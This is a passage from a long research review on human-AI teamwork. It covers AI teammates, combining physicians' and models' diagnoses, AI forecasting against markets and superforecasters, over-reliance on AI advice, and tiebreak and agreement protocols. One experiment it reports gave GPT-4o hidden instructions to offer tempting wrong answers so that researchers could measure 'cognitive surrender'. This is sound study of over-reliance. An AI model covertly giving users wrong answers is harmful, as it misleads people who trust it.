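- *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025) found that neither a supportive nor a contrarian AI teammate significantly changed how much people wrote or how evenly they took part.
- *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) found that all-human teams talked slightly more as a task got harder, while teams with an AI member talked less.

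*Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 17 student teams over five weekly sessions with Gemini 2.5 Flash as a teammate, which the researchers limited to about 30% of turns. In some teams the AI questioned quick agreement, and in others it encouraged quiet members and acknowledged their contributions. Students always rated the encouraging version less helpful, yet teams with that version rated their own collaboration lower at the start and higher at the end.

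The encouragement may have worked slowly, or the students may have bonded over an irritating AI teammate, which some called an "annoying cheerleader". Teams that found the AI less helpful did tend to improve more. No team worked without AI for comparison, and the ratings do not show whether any team became more accurate.

Students also rated the AI more helpful in sessions where it wrote more. A company that designs AI teammates to earn high ratings could therefore make them too talkative.

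### An agent that tracks what teammates believe

A useful teammate needs to notice what others know and what they have missed. Solving the problem alone is not enough. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tests recent models with a teammate only on tasks the models can solve alone. On one task, where the teammate had clues but went quiet, the models chose correctly in only 20% of runs.

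In *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, Westby and Riedl (2023) designed a Bayesian agent that uses a team's messages to estimate what each member believes. Suppose all three facts about the machine part have appeared in a chat, and the agent estimates a 70% chance that Ben has combined them. Ben then suggests booking a repair for Friday. If he would do this 20% of the time when he had combined the facts and 80% of the time when he had not, the agent's estimate falls to 37%. The agent could then remind him of the facts.

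Westby and Riedl tested their model on conversations among 145 people in 29 all-human teams. People struggled to make full use of what their teammates told them, especially when there were many messages. They also gave too little weight to useful but ambiguous evidence. An AI teammate that sends long messages with little new information could make the first problem worse, while one that repeats an overlooked fact at the right moment might help.

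The model could account for about 8% of the variation in final performance from the first quarter of a team's messages. Westby and Riedl calculated that the agent's interventions could make a team perform better than people would alone, but they did not test this with a live team.

### Better proposals and more accurate beliefs

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026) reports a field experiment in which 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day developing ideas for real product problems. They worked alone or in pairs, with or without generative AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side.

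People working alone with AI produced proposals about as good as those of pairs without it. Without AI, researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones. With AI, both produced more balanced proposals.

The experiment measured the quality of proposals rather than the accuracy of beliefs, since there is no single correct proposal. To test accuracy, the researchers could have asked participants to forecast a product's sales and compared the forecasts with actual sales. The study did examine how well people chose among ideas, and found that AI mainly improved the ideas rather than the choice between them.

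People who can get some expertise from AI instead of colleagues may have less reason to learn who knows what. *AI: Not Always a Team Player*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes research finding that AI speeds up team learning at first but can lead to a long-term decline, because individuals learn more slowly without collective knowledge. The Procter & Gamble experiment lasted only a day, so it could not have detected such a decline.

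## Do people and AI systems make different mistakes?

Adding a person to an AI system, or an AI system to a group of people, can improve the pooled judgement even if the newcomer is less accurate. Whether it does depends on how much less accurate the newcomer is, how similar the newcomer's errors are to the existing ones, and how much weight the newcomer's answer gets.

### When a weaker judge helps

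Suppose two unbiased judges estimate the same quantity. The better judge's errors have a standard deviation of s1, the worse judge's have s2, and their correlation is r. If the worse judge's estimate gets a weight of w and the better judge's gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

(1 − w)²s1² + w²s2² + 2w(1 − w)r·s1·s2

At w = 0, the better judge decides alone. Raising w slightly from there changes the variance at a rate of 2r·s1·s2 − 2s1², which is negative only if r is less than s1/s2. The worse judge therefore deserves a positive weight only if the error correlation is below s1/s2. The best weight is

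w = (s1² − r·s1·s2)/(s1² + s2² − 2r·s1·s2)

If s1 = 1, s2 = 2 and r = 0.2, the correlation is below the threshold of 0.5, so the worse judge can help. But a simple average raises the error variance from 1 to 1.45, because it gives the worse judge too much weight. The best weight for the worse judge is 0.6/4.2, or about 14%, which lowers the variance to 0.91.

To see why the threshold is s1/s2, suppose the errors follow a bell curve and the better judge's estimate is 10 too high. The worse judge's estimate will then be r × (s2/s1) × 10 = 4 too high on average. It tends to be below the better judge's estimate, as the truth is, so moving the better judge's estimate slightly towards it helps. If the correlation were 0.5, the worse judge's estimate would also be 10 too high on average, and we couldn't tell from their disagreement which way to move.

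The table keeps the correlation at 0.2 and the better judge's error variance at 1.

| Size of the worse judge's errors (s2/s1) | Best weight for the worse judge | Variance with the best weight | Variance of a simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | 26% | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.91 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.98 | 2.80 |
| 5 | 0% | 1.00 | 7.00 |

The best weight on the worse judge's estimate is negative if the correlation is above the threshold. For example, at a correlation of 0.8 with s2 = 2, the best rule moves the better judge's estimate away from the worse judge's. Few groups know their error correlations well enough to risk using a negative weight.

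### Diagnosing patients from written cases

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, found that groups combining physicians and models diagnosed more accurately than groups of only physicians or only models. The study combined 40,762 diagnoses by physicians with those of five language models on 2,133 written cases. Physicians gave one diagnosis or a ranked list, and each model listed its five most likely diagnoses.

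The researchers first matched different names for the same disease. They then gave a diagnosis 1 point for first place on a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. They multiplied these points by a weight based on how accurate the list's source was on other cases. Each model had its own weight, but the physicians all shared one, because many of them had diagnosed only a few cases.

With this scoring, an answer can win even if nobody ranked it first. Suppose a patient has a blood clot in the lung. A physician lists pneumonia first, one model lists heart failure first and a second model lists an inflamed heart lining first, but all three list a clot second. With equal weights, the clot scores 1.5 points and each of the other diagnoses scores 1.

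Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average physician, usually helped slightly. Adding a single physician also improved every model, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. The table shows how often one source listed a correct diagnosis that another had missed, with ranges covering the five models.

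| Who missed the correct diagnosis | Share of cases they missed | Who else might list it | Share of missed cases in which they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 34–54% | One physician | 30–38% |
| One model | 34–54% | Five physicians combined | 55–65% |
| One physician | 49% | One model | 31–51% |
| Five physicians combined | 22% | One model | 17–32% |

When a physician and a model were both wrong, they put the same wrong disease first less often than two wrong models did. There are tens of thousands of possible diseases, so wrong answers tend to be spread across many of them, while correct answers all name the same one. A yes-or-no question lacks this advantage because everyone who gets it wrong gives the same answer.

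Hospitals may see smaller gains than these. The cases came from a training platform that may have left out very common and very rare problems, and Zöller and colleagues consider the improvement a probable upper limit. Current models are far better than those tested, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and would probably miss fewer diagnoses. The physicians and models never talked to each other, so the study provides evidence about pooling answers rather than discussion.

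### Spotting altered headlines

To benefit from its members making different mistakes, a group also needs to know whose answers to trust. Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, asked 18 language models whether news headlines were genuine and compared their answers with those of people in an earlier study. Half of the headlines were genuine, and in the rest the researchers had swapped the groups being compared, such as men and women.

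One study measured how strongly two judges tended to be right and wrong on the same headlines, using a statistic that runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means their mistakes are unrelated. It averaged 0.39 between people and 0.86 between AI models, so the models' mistakes were much more alike than people's. In mixed groups, the average was 0.55.

The table shows how accurate groups of eight were under three ways of combining answers. The "top models" scored highest on a general knowledge test.

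| Group | Simple average | One learned weight per member | Learned weights that vary by subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.1% | 67.1% | 74.9% |
| Random models | 65.2% | 70.3% | 70.1% |
| People and random models | 64.1% | 70.4% | 77.7% |
| Top models | 65.4% | 73.8% | 75.2% |
| People and top models | 67.8% | 77.2% | 81.3% |

With a simple average, replacing some randomly chosen models with people lowered accuracy slightly. The people made different mistakes from the models, but they also made more mistakes. The average person was right 55% of the time and the average model 61%. The mixed groups gained most when the weights could differ between headlines about age, ethnicity and gender, because some people were good judges of one subject and poor judges of another. Learning these weights required headlines whose status the researchers already knew.

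People and models also shared some errors. On average, people rated genuine good-news headlines about white people as 17 percentage points more likely to be true than those about African Americans. The gap was 24 points for the models' average and 21 for a simple average of people and random models. In the groups of people and top models, weights that varied by subject reduced the gap to 4 points.

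### When a person makes the forecast worse

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) shows what can happen when one judge is much better than the other. It describes a venture-forecasting tournament that used 30 technology projects still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Language models, 346 managers and three investors with business degrees, all given the same information, compared the projects in pairs or ranked them by how much each would raise.

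The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.74 with the final ranking, compared with 0.45 for the best investor's. Combining the two gave 0.67, better than the investor alone but worse than the model alone. Combining Gemini 2.5 Pro with another strong model gave 0.77, but with only 30 projects this small gain could easily be due to chance.

Better weights would probably not have helped much. If the combined ranking was roughly an equal average, its score of 0.67 implies a correlation of about 0.58 between the model's and the investor's rankings. With that correlation, even ideally weighted rankings would have scored less than 0.01 higher than the model alone. The investor was less accurate and added almost no information beyond what was in the model's ranking.

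Csaszar and colleagues call this an "augmentation trap", in which a final human check adds error to a machine's better judgement. But the result may depend on how accuracy is measured. The managers' combined ranking had a correlation of only 0.19 with the final ranking, but their top five projects raised 85% as much money as the actual top five. That was comparable to the results of some of the best models and well above the best investor's 50%. The managers' ranking would therefore have been much more useful for choosing a few investments than its correlation suggests.

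### Adding a model to a market price

A prediction market already combines many people's evidence, so a model can improve on the market's forecast only if it has information the traders lack or corrects an error they share. In *FORECASTGYM*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) tested this with a benchmark whose first questions opened in September. They saved the results that four web search services returned for 150 open questions on the markets Polymarket and Kalshi, then asked language models to forecast from those results.

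On the 144 questions that could be scored, the market price just before the event had a Brier score of 0.176 (lower is better). The five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored between 0.208 and 0.244. Averaging the models' forecasts was no better than the best single model, and even a blend weighted towards the market price did worse than the price alone.

The researchers used a language model to diagnose the forecasts that trailed the market most. It attributed almost three times as much of the gap to public information missing from the search results as to misreading the results. On one question about an album's first-week sales, the search results included projections of at most 46,000 copies. The market gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000, and the album sold 61,000. The models also sometimes misread good evidence. When asked whether more than 225 ships would pass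 through the Panama Canal in a week, all the models read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226. Three of them still put the chance at 43–60%, compared with the market's 6%.

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, explain when a model should influence an existing forecast. Write g for the existing forecast, f for the model's forecast and y for the outcome, which is 1 or 0. The best combination moves from g towards f by a fraction

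λ = average of (f − g)(y − g) / average of (f − g)²

The model should get a positive weight if the truth tends to lie on the same side of the existing forecast as the model's estimate. For two unbiased judges, this reduces to the earlier condition that the error correlation be below s1/s2.

Suppose that on a set of similar questions the market's forecast is 70%, a model's is 55%, and the event happens 67% of the time. The model's forecast is off by 12 points and the market's by only 3. But the market's forecast is too high and the model's is lower, so the best forecast is 67%, a fifth of the way from the market's to the model's.

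Tiwari and colleagues applied this to 4,974 past questions that already had forecasts from markets, groups of forecasters or statistical methods. The best of their four models had a Brier score of 0.095, against 0.076 for the existing forecasts after recalibration. Adding the models to those forecasts with learned weights still lowered the score to 0.073, a 3.35% improvement.

The benefit was smaller where more people had taken part. The models' combined weight averaged 20% in the quarter of markets and crowds with the lowest participation and 3% in the quarter with the highest. If all four models' forecasts were 15 points higher than the existing forecast, they would raise it by about 3 points in the low-participation group and less than half a point in the high-participation group. Busy markets may already reflect most of the information in the models' forecasts, but participation wasn't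 randomly assigned, so other differences could explain the pattern.

This helps reconcile the two studies. The improvement in the larger study was also too small to distinguish from zero on Polymarket, one of ForecastGym's two markets. And with 144 questions, ForecastGym could easily have missed a gain of 3%.

The gain needs confirmation, because it was similar in size but statistically inconclusive in a separate test on 1,173 later questions. The models were fairly small, could not search the web and made their forecasts retrospectively. A stronger model with good search might add more, but only if it doesn't simply follow the existing forecast. The models added half as much value when they were shown that forecast.

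### How accurate are AI forecasters?

The best AI systems now forecast about as accurately as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. Half of its questions concern data series such as share prices, and half come from prediction markets and other forecasting platforms. On the questions from markets and platforms, a system from Cassi AI became the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

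The institute could not reject the hypothesis that Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate (p = 0.41). That makes them "statistically indistinguishable", but the uncertainty was large enough that either could be more accurate. The institute also used superforecasts from 2024 and a statistical adjustment to compare performance on different questions. It warned that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

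Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that the 2024 baseline understates what superforecasters can do, because they worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Teamwork improved accuracy in earlier tournaments. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable.

The institute also suspects that some models mostly copy market prices, after finding a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices the model had seen. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) therefore compares the scores of ForecastBench entries with the score a forecaster would get by submitting the price shown in each question. The table uses the benchmark's scale for market questions in August 2026, where higher scores are better.

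| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | 50 |
| The benchmark's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did significantly better after Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and either result would have been significant if tested alone. Both had seen the price, so the comparison between them was fair in that respect. Copying the price would explain why many models get respectable scores, but not how Cassi's system scored better than the price.

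*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the group Vaticinus Research, reports that leading models added almost no information beyond the price of a busy market across 25 rounds of ForecastBench. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much, but their figure comes from a single round.

A newer comparison avoids the problem of the 2024 baseline. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly has ten professional forecasters compete with AI systems on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals as a team beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four professionals still ranked above every individual AI system. A team of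 all 274 AI systems did worse than the top ten, trailing the professionals by 12 points.

The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published results by early December.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, recounts a company founder's claim that an AI system turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Such profits would show that AI can find errors in market prices. But founders whose systems lost money have less reason to mention it, so a few success stories don't show how common such profits are.

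### What people can still add

People are still useful when AI systems match their accuracy. Unless their errors are identical, the average of a superforecaster's forecast and an equally good AI system's forecast should be more accurate than either alone. The size of the improvement can't be calculated from their separate scores.

A person's forecast becomes less useful as AI systems become more accurate than people. If the errors of a person and a system have a correlation of 0.2, and the person's errors are three times as large, the person's forecast should get a weight of only 5%. Including it cuts the error variance by about 2% compared with using the system's forecast alone. Organisations would then do better to use people selectively. Zöller and colleagues suggest consulting another physician only if the first one disagrees with the models or is unsure.

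Private information is likely to last longer as a human contribution, because greater ability does not by itself give an AI system access to it. The physicians and models read the same case notes, and everyone in the venture tournament saw the same project information, so these studies compared how people and AI systems interpret shared evidence. They couldn't measure the value of knowing something the AI system had never seen, such as how a patient looked when describing the pain.

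Averaging forecasts may waste information that only one forecaster has. Suppose an AI system gives a delivery an 80% chance of arriving on time, but Carla has just heard from the warehouse that the part is out of stock. That news is eight times as likely if the delivery will be late as if it will be on time, so it changes the odds from 4 to 1 in favour to 2 to 1 against, or a 33% chance. If Carla's forecast gets a weight of only 14%, based on her past forecasts, the weighted average is still 73%. The weight is too low here because it doesn't take into account what she has just learned. If the system were told about the warehouse, it could revise its own forecast to 33%.

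Some private information is private only because nobody has given it to the AI system. A company can connect a model to its sales records or stock levels, and the people who used to supply those facts will then have less to add. Csaszar and colleagues expect companies to compete less on the quality of their predictions and more on the information they put into them. People would still have to gather unrecorded information by examining a patient, visiting a factory or asking a colleague.

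## Should a group see an AI system's answer before forming its own?

People can use an AI system's answer as advice before deciding, or they can answer first and count the AI's answer as a separate vote. Advice lets people ignore the AI when they know it is wrong. But they have to tell good answers from bad ones, and once they have seen the AI's answer, their own is no longer independent evidence. Separate votes stay independent, but the group then needs a rule for settling disagreements.

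### Do people with AI advice beat the AI alone?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people, AI systems and combinations of the two on the same tasks. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output.

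The review measures differences with g, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Across 370 comparisons, the combinations beat people working alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the person and the AI by 0.23. If the standard deviation were 10 points, those gaps would be 6.4 and 2.3 points. So advice usually helped the person who received it, but it did not usually produce complementarity, which means beating both the person and the AI. Complementarity is a demanding standard, since an organisation may not know in advance which of the two is better.

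The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat people by 0.46 when they were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks that other researchers had tested in the same way.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
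| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

One suggested explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Another is that a much weaker judge's opinion deserves little weight, but someone who makes the final decision can give their own opinion as much weight as they like.

The type of task mattered too. Combinations did worse than the better member by 0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options, but better by 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The 0.19 figure comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

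These experiments predate most current models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore built a review that covers only generative AI and that AI agents keep up to date. By October 2026 it included 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, but fell short of the better of people or AI working alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. The rest can show that AI helped people, but not whether people improved on what the AI could do alone.

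In the newer analysis, combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. The earlier review found no significant effect of dividing the work, but only three of its experiments assigned the parts in advance. The newer finding is a correlation, so something else about the experiments that divided the work may explain it. AI agents extracted the data for the newer analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

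Most experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review. Only ten included conditions that told participants the right answers as they went along. When people received explanations without this feedback, human–AI combinations fell short of the better member by 0.31. When people received both, the combinations outperformed the better member by 0.30, but the 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so this result is also only correlational.

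### Accepting wrong answers

People over-rely on an AI system when they accept its wrong answers, and under-rely on it when they reject its right ones. In two sets of experiments from 2026, researchers gave people wrong answers to see how they would respond.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could also consult Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that got these questions wrong almost every time. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the model declined 6%.

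In a later experiment, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with a reminder before every question. The last column of the table is 100% minus the other two.

| Arrangement | Said they didn't know | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
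| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Under these rules, answering pays only if you are more than 50% likely to be right. By the table's figures, people without AI would lose about 3 cents over the six questions, and people with AI about 36 cents. Money made people with AI consult the model less often and decline to answer slightly more often, but they still answered far more questions than people without AI.

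With AI, some people must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right, because across the groups with no money at stake, 27.5% of answers were correct without AI and 9.2% with it. People were also much more confident with AI, averaging 76 out of 100 in the experiment that measured confidence, compared with 30 without it. When the model's answer appeared on screen unrequested, people declined to answer 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without AI.

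Better models would make fewer of these mistakes. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed the hardest question but often got the others right. The participants may have been sensible to trust a usually reliable source over their own guesses, since they had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong. Because the questions were chosen this way, the experiments show what happens when the AI is wrong, but not whether using it does more harm than good overall.

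In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people puzzles in which a wrong answer comes easily to mind. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

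In the first experiment, people without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to the AI solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

The 80% figure overstates the AI's influence. People working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong, and many would have given the AI's wrong answer anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. By the same figures, if people kept using the AI in the same way, access to it would raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. But people with access were more confident (77% compared with 65%), even though about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

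In another of their experiments, some participants earned money for right answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They still followed most of the wrong advice, but they rejected 42% of it, compared with 20% for other participants, and followed slightly more of the right advice. Because the same people received both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't show which of the two helped.

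### Letting a second person break ties

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called a hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI system each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also judges the case without AI help, decides between them.

Suppose people are right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and everyone's errors are independent. The first person and the AI are both right in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of cases. Only the person is right in 14% and only the AI is right in 24%, so they disagree in 38%. The second person gets 70% of those disagreements right, which adds 26.6 percentage points, so the tree is right 82.6% of the time. When there are two possible answers, the tree gives the same result as a majority vote between two people and an AI, but the second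 person works on only 38% of the cases.

The next table compares the tree with giving one person the AI's answer, using the same accuracies. It assumes the person changes their mind only if the AI disagrees with them.

| What happens when the AI and the first person disagree | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| The person never changes their mind | 70% |
| The person accepts 34% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones | 75% |
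| The person always accepts the AI's answer | 80% |
| A second person decides independently | 82.6% |
| The person accepts every right answer and no wrong ones | 94% |

Advice could therefore beat the tree by a wide margin if people were good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Berger and colleagues found that people were far from good at this, and the second row uses their observed rates.

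They compared the two methods on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on topics such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and false headlines. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall.

The advantage came from cases in which the AI was right and the first person was wrong. People who saw the AI's answer adopted it in only 34% of these cases, while independent tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71%. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, people who saw its answer rejected it 80% of the time, while tiebreakers did so only 47% of the time. The tiebreakers' lower rate suggests that cases the AI gets wrong also tend to be hard for people.

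The tree did better because the AI was usually right when it disagreed with the person. They disagreed in about 34 cases out of 100, and the AI was right in about 21 of those and wrong in about 13. Tiebreakers would get about 21 of the 34 cases right (15 where the AI was right and 6 where it was wrong), and people with advice would get about 17 or 18 (7 and 10).

These people were much more stubborn than Shaw and Nave's participants, perhaps partly because of timing. Shaw and Nave's participants could ask the AI before working anything out themselves. In at least two of the ten datasets, on deepfakes and on whether offenders would be rearrested, people answered first, then saw the AI's answer and decided whether to revise their own. Answering first may make people less willing to change their minds, whether the AI is right or wrong. The tasks and AI systems also differed, so this explanation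 needs a direct test.

If it is right, asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer solves only part of the problem. Someone who didn't give the first answer also needs to settle the disagreement.

### When the tree is worth its cost

The tree needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. At those rates, a clinic with 1,000 scans would need 220 to 490 extra readings. Some of the tree's advantage may come from this extra work rather than from independence. Comparing the tree with a method in which a second person also sees the AI's advice would separate the two effects. The study's comparison also recombined answers people had already given, so it doesn't show how a live team would use the tree.

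Even with explanations, advice usually led to less accurate answers than the tree. Berger and colleagues compared the tree with 16 versions of advice that came with explanations. The tree was more accurate in 11 comparisons, about equal in two and less accurate in three. Those three all involved fake hotel reviews, which unaided people judged correctly only 51% of the time, so the tiebreakers were close to guessing.

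A very accurate AI poses a similar problem. If errors are independent and each person is right 70% of the time, the tree is more accurate than the AI alone only when the AI is right less than 84.5% of the time. Above that level, two people who agree with each other but disagree with the AI are more likely to be wrong than right, yet their answer still overrides the AI's in the tree. An AI that is right 90% of the time would be more accurate alone than the tree, which would be right 86.8% of the time.

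A better tiebreaker can fix this. If the second person in the last example were an expert who was right 90% of the time, the tree's accuracy would rise to 93.6%. Berger and colleagues therefore suggest saving senior staff for the disagreements. In their data, the tree did 6 to 17 points better than AI advice when the tiebreaker was strong, and 1 to 3 points worse when the tiebreaker was weak.

### Weighting answers by confidence

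A group can also settle disagreements without a second person, by giving more weight to the more confident prediction. Suppose the AI predicts that a delivery will be on time, and it has been right 80% of the time when this confident. Carla predicts that the delivery will be late, and she has been right 60% of the time at her level of confidence. Taken separately, the AI's prediction gives odds of 4 to 1 that the delivery will be on time, and Carla's gives odds of 3 to 2 that it will be late. If their errors are independent and both outcomes were equally likely to begin with, the combined odds are about 2.7 to 1 in favour of on time, or a 73% chance. If Carla had instead been right 95% of the time at her level of confidence, the combined odds would be 4.75 to 1 in favour of late.

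Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, learned such weights from past answers. They showed 171 neuroscience experts two versions of a study's summary, one with altered results, and asked which was real and how confident they were. Three versions of the language model Llama 2 did the same task. The models were slightly more accurate than the experts, but adding an expert's answer improved accuracy whether it was combined with one, two or all three models.

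This was possible because experts and models were more often right when they were more confident, and different questions were difficult for each. Yáñez and colleagues avoided the best models available, since a far better model might leave the expert with nothing to add. Llama 2 is now very old, so the experiment is better evidence for the method than for what experts can add to today's models.

This method works best if people report their confidence before they see the AI's answer. In Shaw and Nave's experiment with feedback, people with access to the AI were about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. A rule that gave extra weight to their confidence would sometimes count the AI's mistake twice.

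No rule for choosing between two answers can help when both are wrong. Suppose a person and an AI are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, both are wrong on 7.2% of the questions, so choosing the right answer every time they disagree would give 92.8% accuracy. If the correlation is 0.8, both are wrong on 16.8%, and the maximum accuracy falls to 83.2%.

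Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that above a certain error correlation, no rule based on the members' answers and confidence can beat the better member. For two equally accurate members, they put this cut-off at roughly the members' accuracy, which is 0.8 in this example.

That limit is too strict. Guo and colleagues' formula is exact only when members are right about half the time, and it contradicts their claim that highly accurate members need almost unrelated errors. In the standard model they start from, each member's evidence varies along a bell curve. Two equally accurate members can then always gain something by adding up the strength of their evidence, unless their evidence is identical. If both are right 80% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.83, the gain is about 0.2 percentage points. Strongly correlated errors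 therefore make the benefit tiny but don't eliminate it. The argument also leaves out discussion, which can produce an answer that neither member had at the start.

### Exchanging predictions until they agree

A person and an AI system could instead respond to each other several times. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) introduces a procedure for this. For example, a model might have learned from far more patients than a doctor has seen, while the doctor knows how this patient reacted to touch. The model gives a probability, the doctor replies with another, and they take turns until their probabilities are close enough. Later they learn what happened, and they repeat the process with the next patient.

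Aumann's agreement theorem assumes ideal reasoners, but Collina and colleagues' procedure requires only *conversation calibration*, which is much weaker. For the model to meet this requirement, the event must happen in 70% of the cases where the doctor has just estimated 60% and the model then predicts 70%. The model's predictions must match the actual frequency in the same way for every other pair of numbers, and the doctor's replies must meet the same requirement. Each has to take account of only the other's last number, not the whole conversation.

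This is enough to end large disagreements eventually. When the event happens 70% of the time, the average squared error is 0.22 for a forecast of 60% and 0.21 for a forecast of 70%. The improvement of 0.01 is the square of the 10-point change. In general, a calibrated reply reduces the average squared error by the square of the change it makes to the forecast. Squared error can't fall below zero, so the two can't keep making large changes for long, and they become more accurate the longer they talk before agreeing.

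The limit on the number of messages is the same one Aaronson proved for ideal reasoners. For example, coming within 10 percentage points of each other in 90% of cases takes at most 1,000 messages.

They can also exchange recommended actions, such as which test to order, without stating any probabilities. They stop when each thinks the other's choice is almost as good as their own. If "almost" means within 10% of the range from the worst possible result to the best, they need at most 100 messages in 90% of cases. Both figures are worst-case limits, but 100 messages is still more than any doctor would exchange about one patient.

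Agreement still doesn't guarantee that the two parties have used all their evidence, as the example of the two tossed coins showed. In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) identify a condition that helps. Whenever the combined evidence could improve on a constant guess, one party's evidence alone must be able to improve on it at least slightly. If this holds, and both parties use their own evidence well at every step, their final predictions are at least as accurate as those of the best rule, from a chosen set, that uses the combined evidence. The coins fail this condition because seeing one coin doesn't help predict whether the two differ.

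A programmer can convert any predictive model into one that approximately meets the calibration requirement, whoever it is talking to, but nobody can do this for the doctor. In Marcoccia and colleagues' study, participants with AI available and no money at stake had an average confidence of 76 out of 100 but were right about 10% of the time. The researchers had chosen those questions to mislead the model, so people should usually do better. Still, a doctor who rarely learns whether a diagnosis was right has little chance to become well calibrated, because calibration depends on that feedback.

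## Can an AI system improve a group's discussion?

AI systems can also shape how people reason with each other by drafting a statement for a group to accept, questioning people before they talk, or arguing a case in front of them. Some researchers who test these systems measure whether people agree, while others measure how well they discuss or whether their beliefs become more accurate. A system that improves one of these may not improve the others. GPT-4o, for example, got groups to mention more facts about three cities, but the groups didn't choose any better among them.

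### Drafting a statement that everyone can accept

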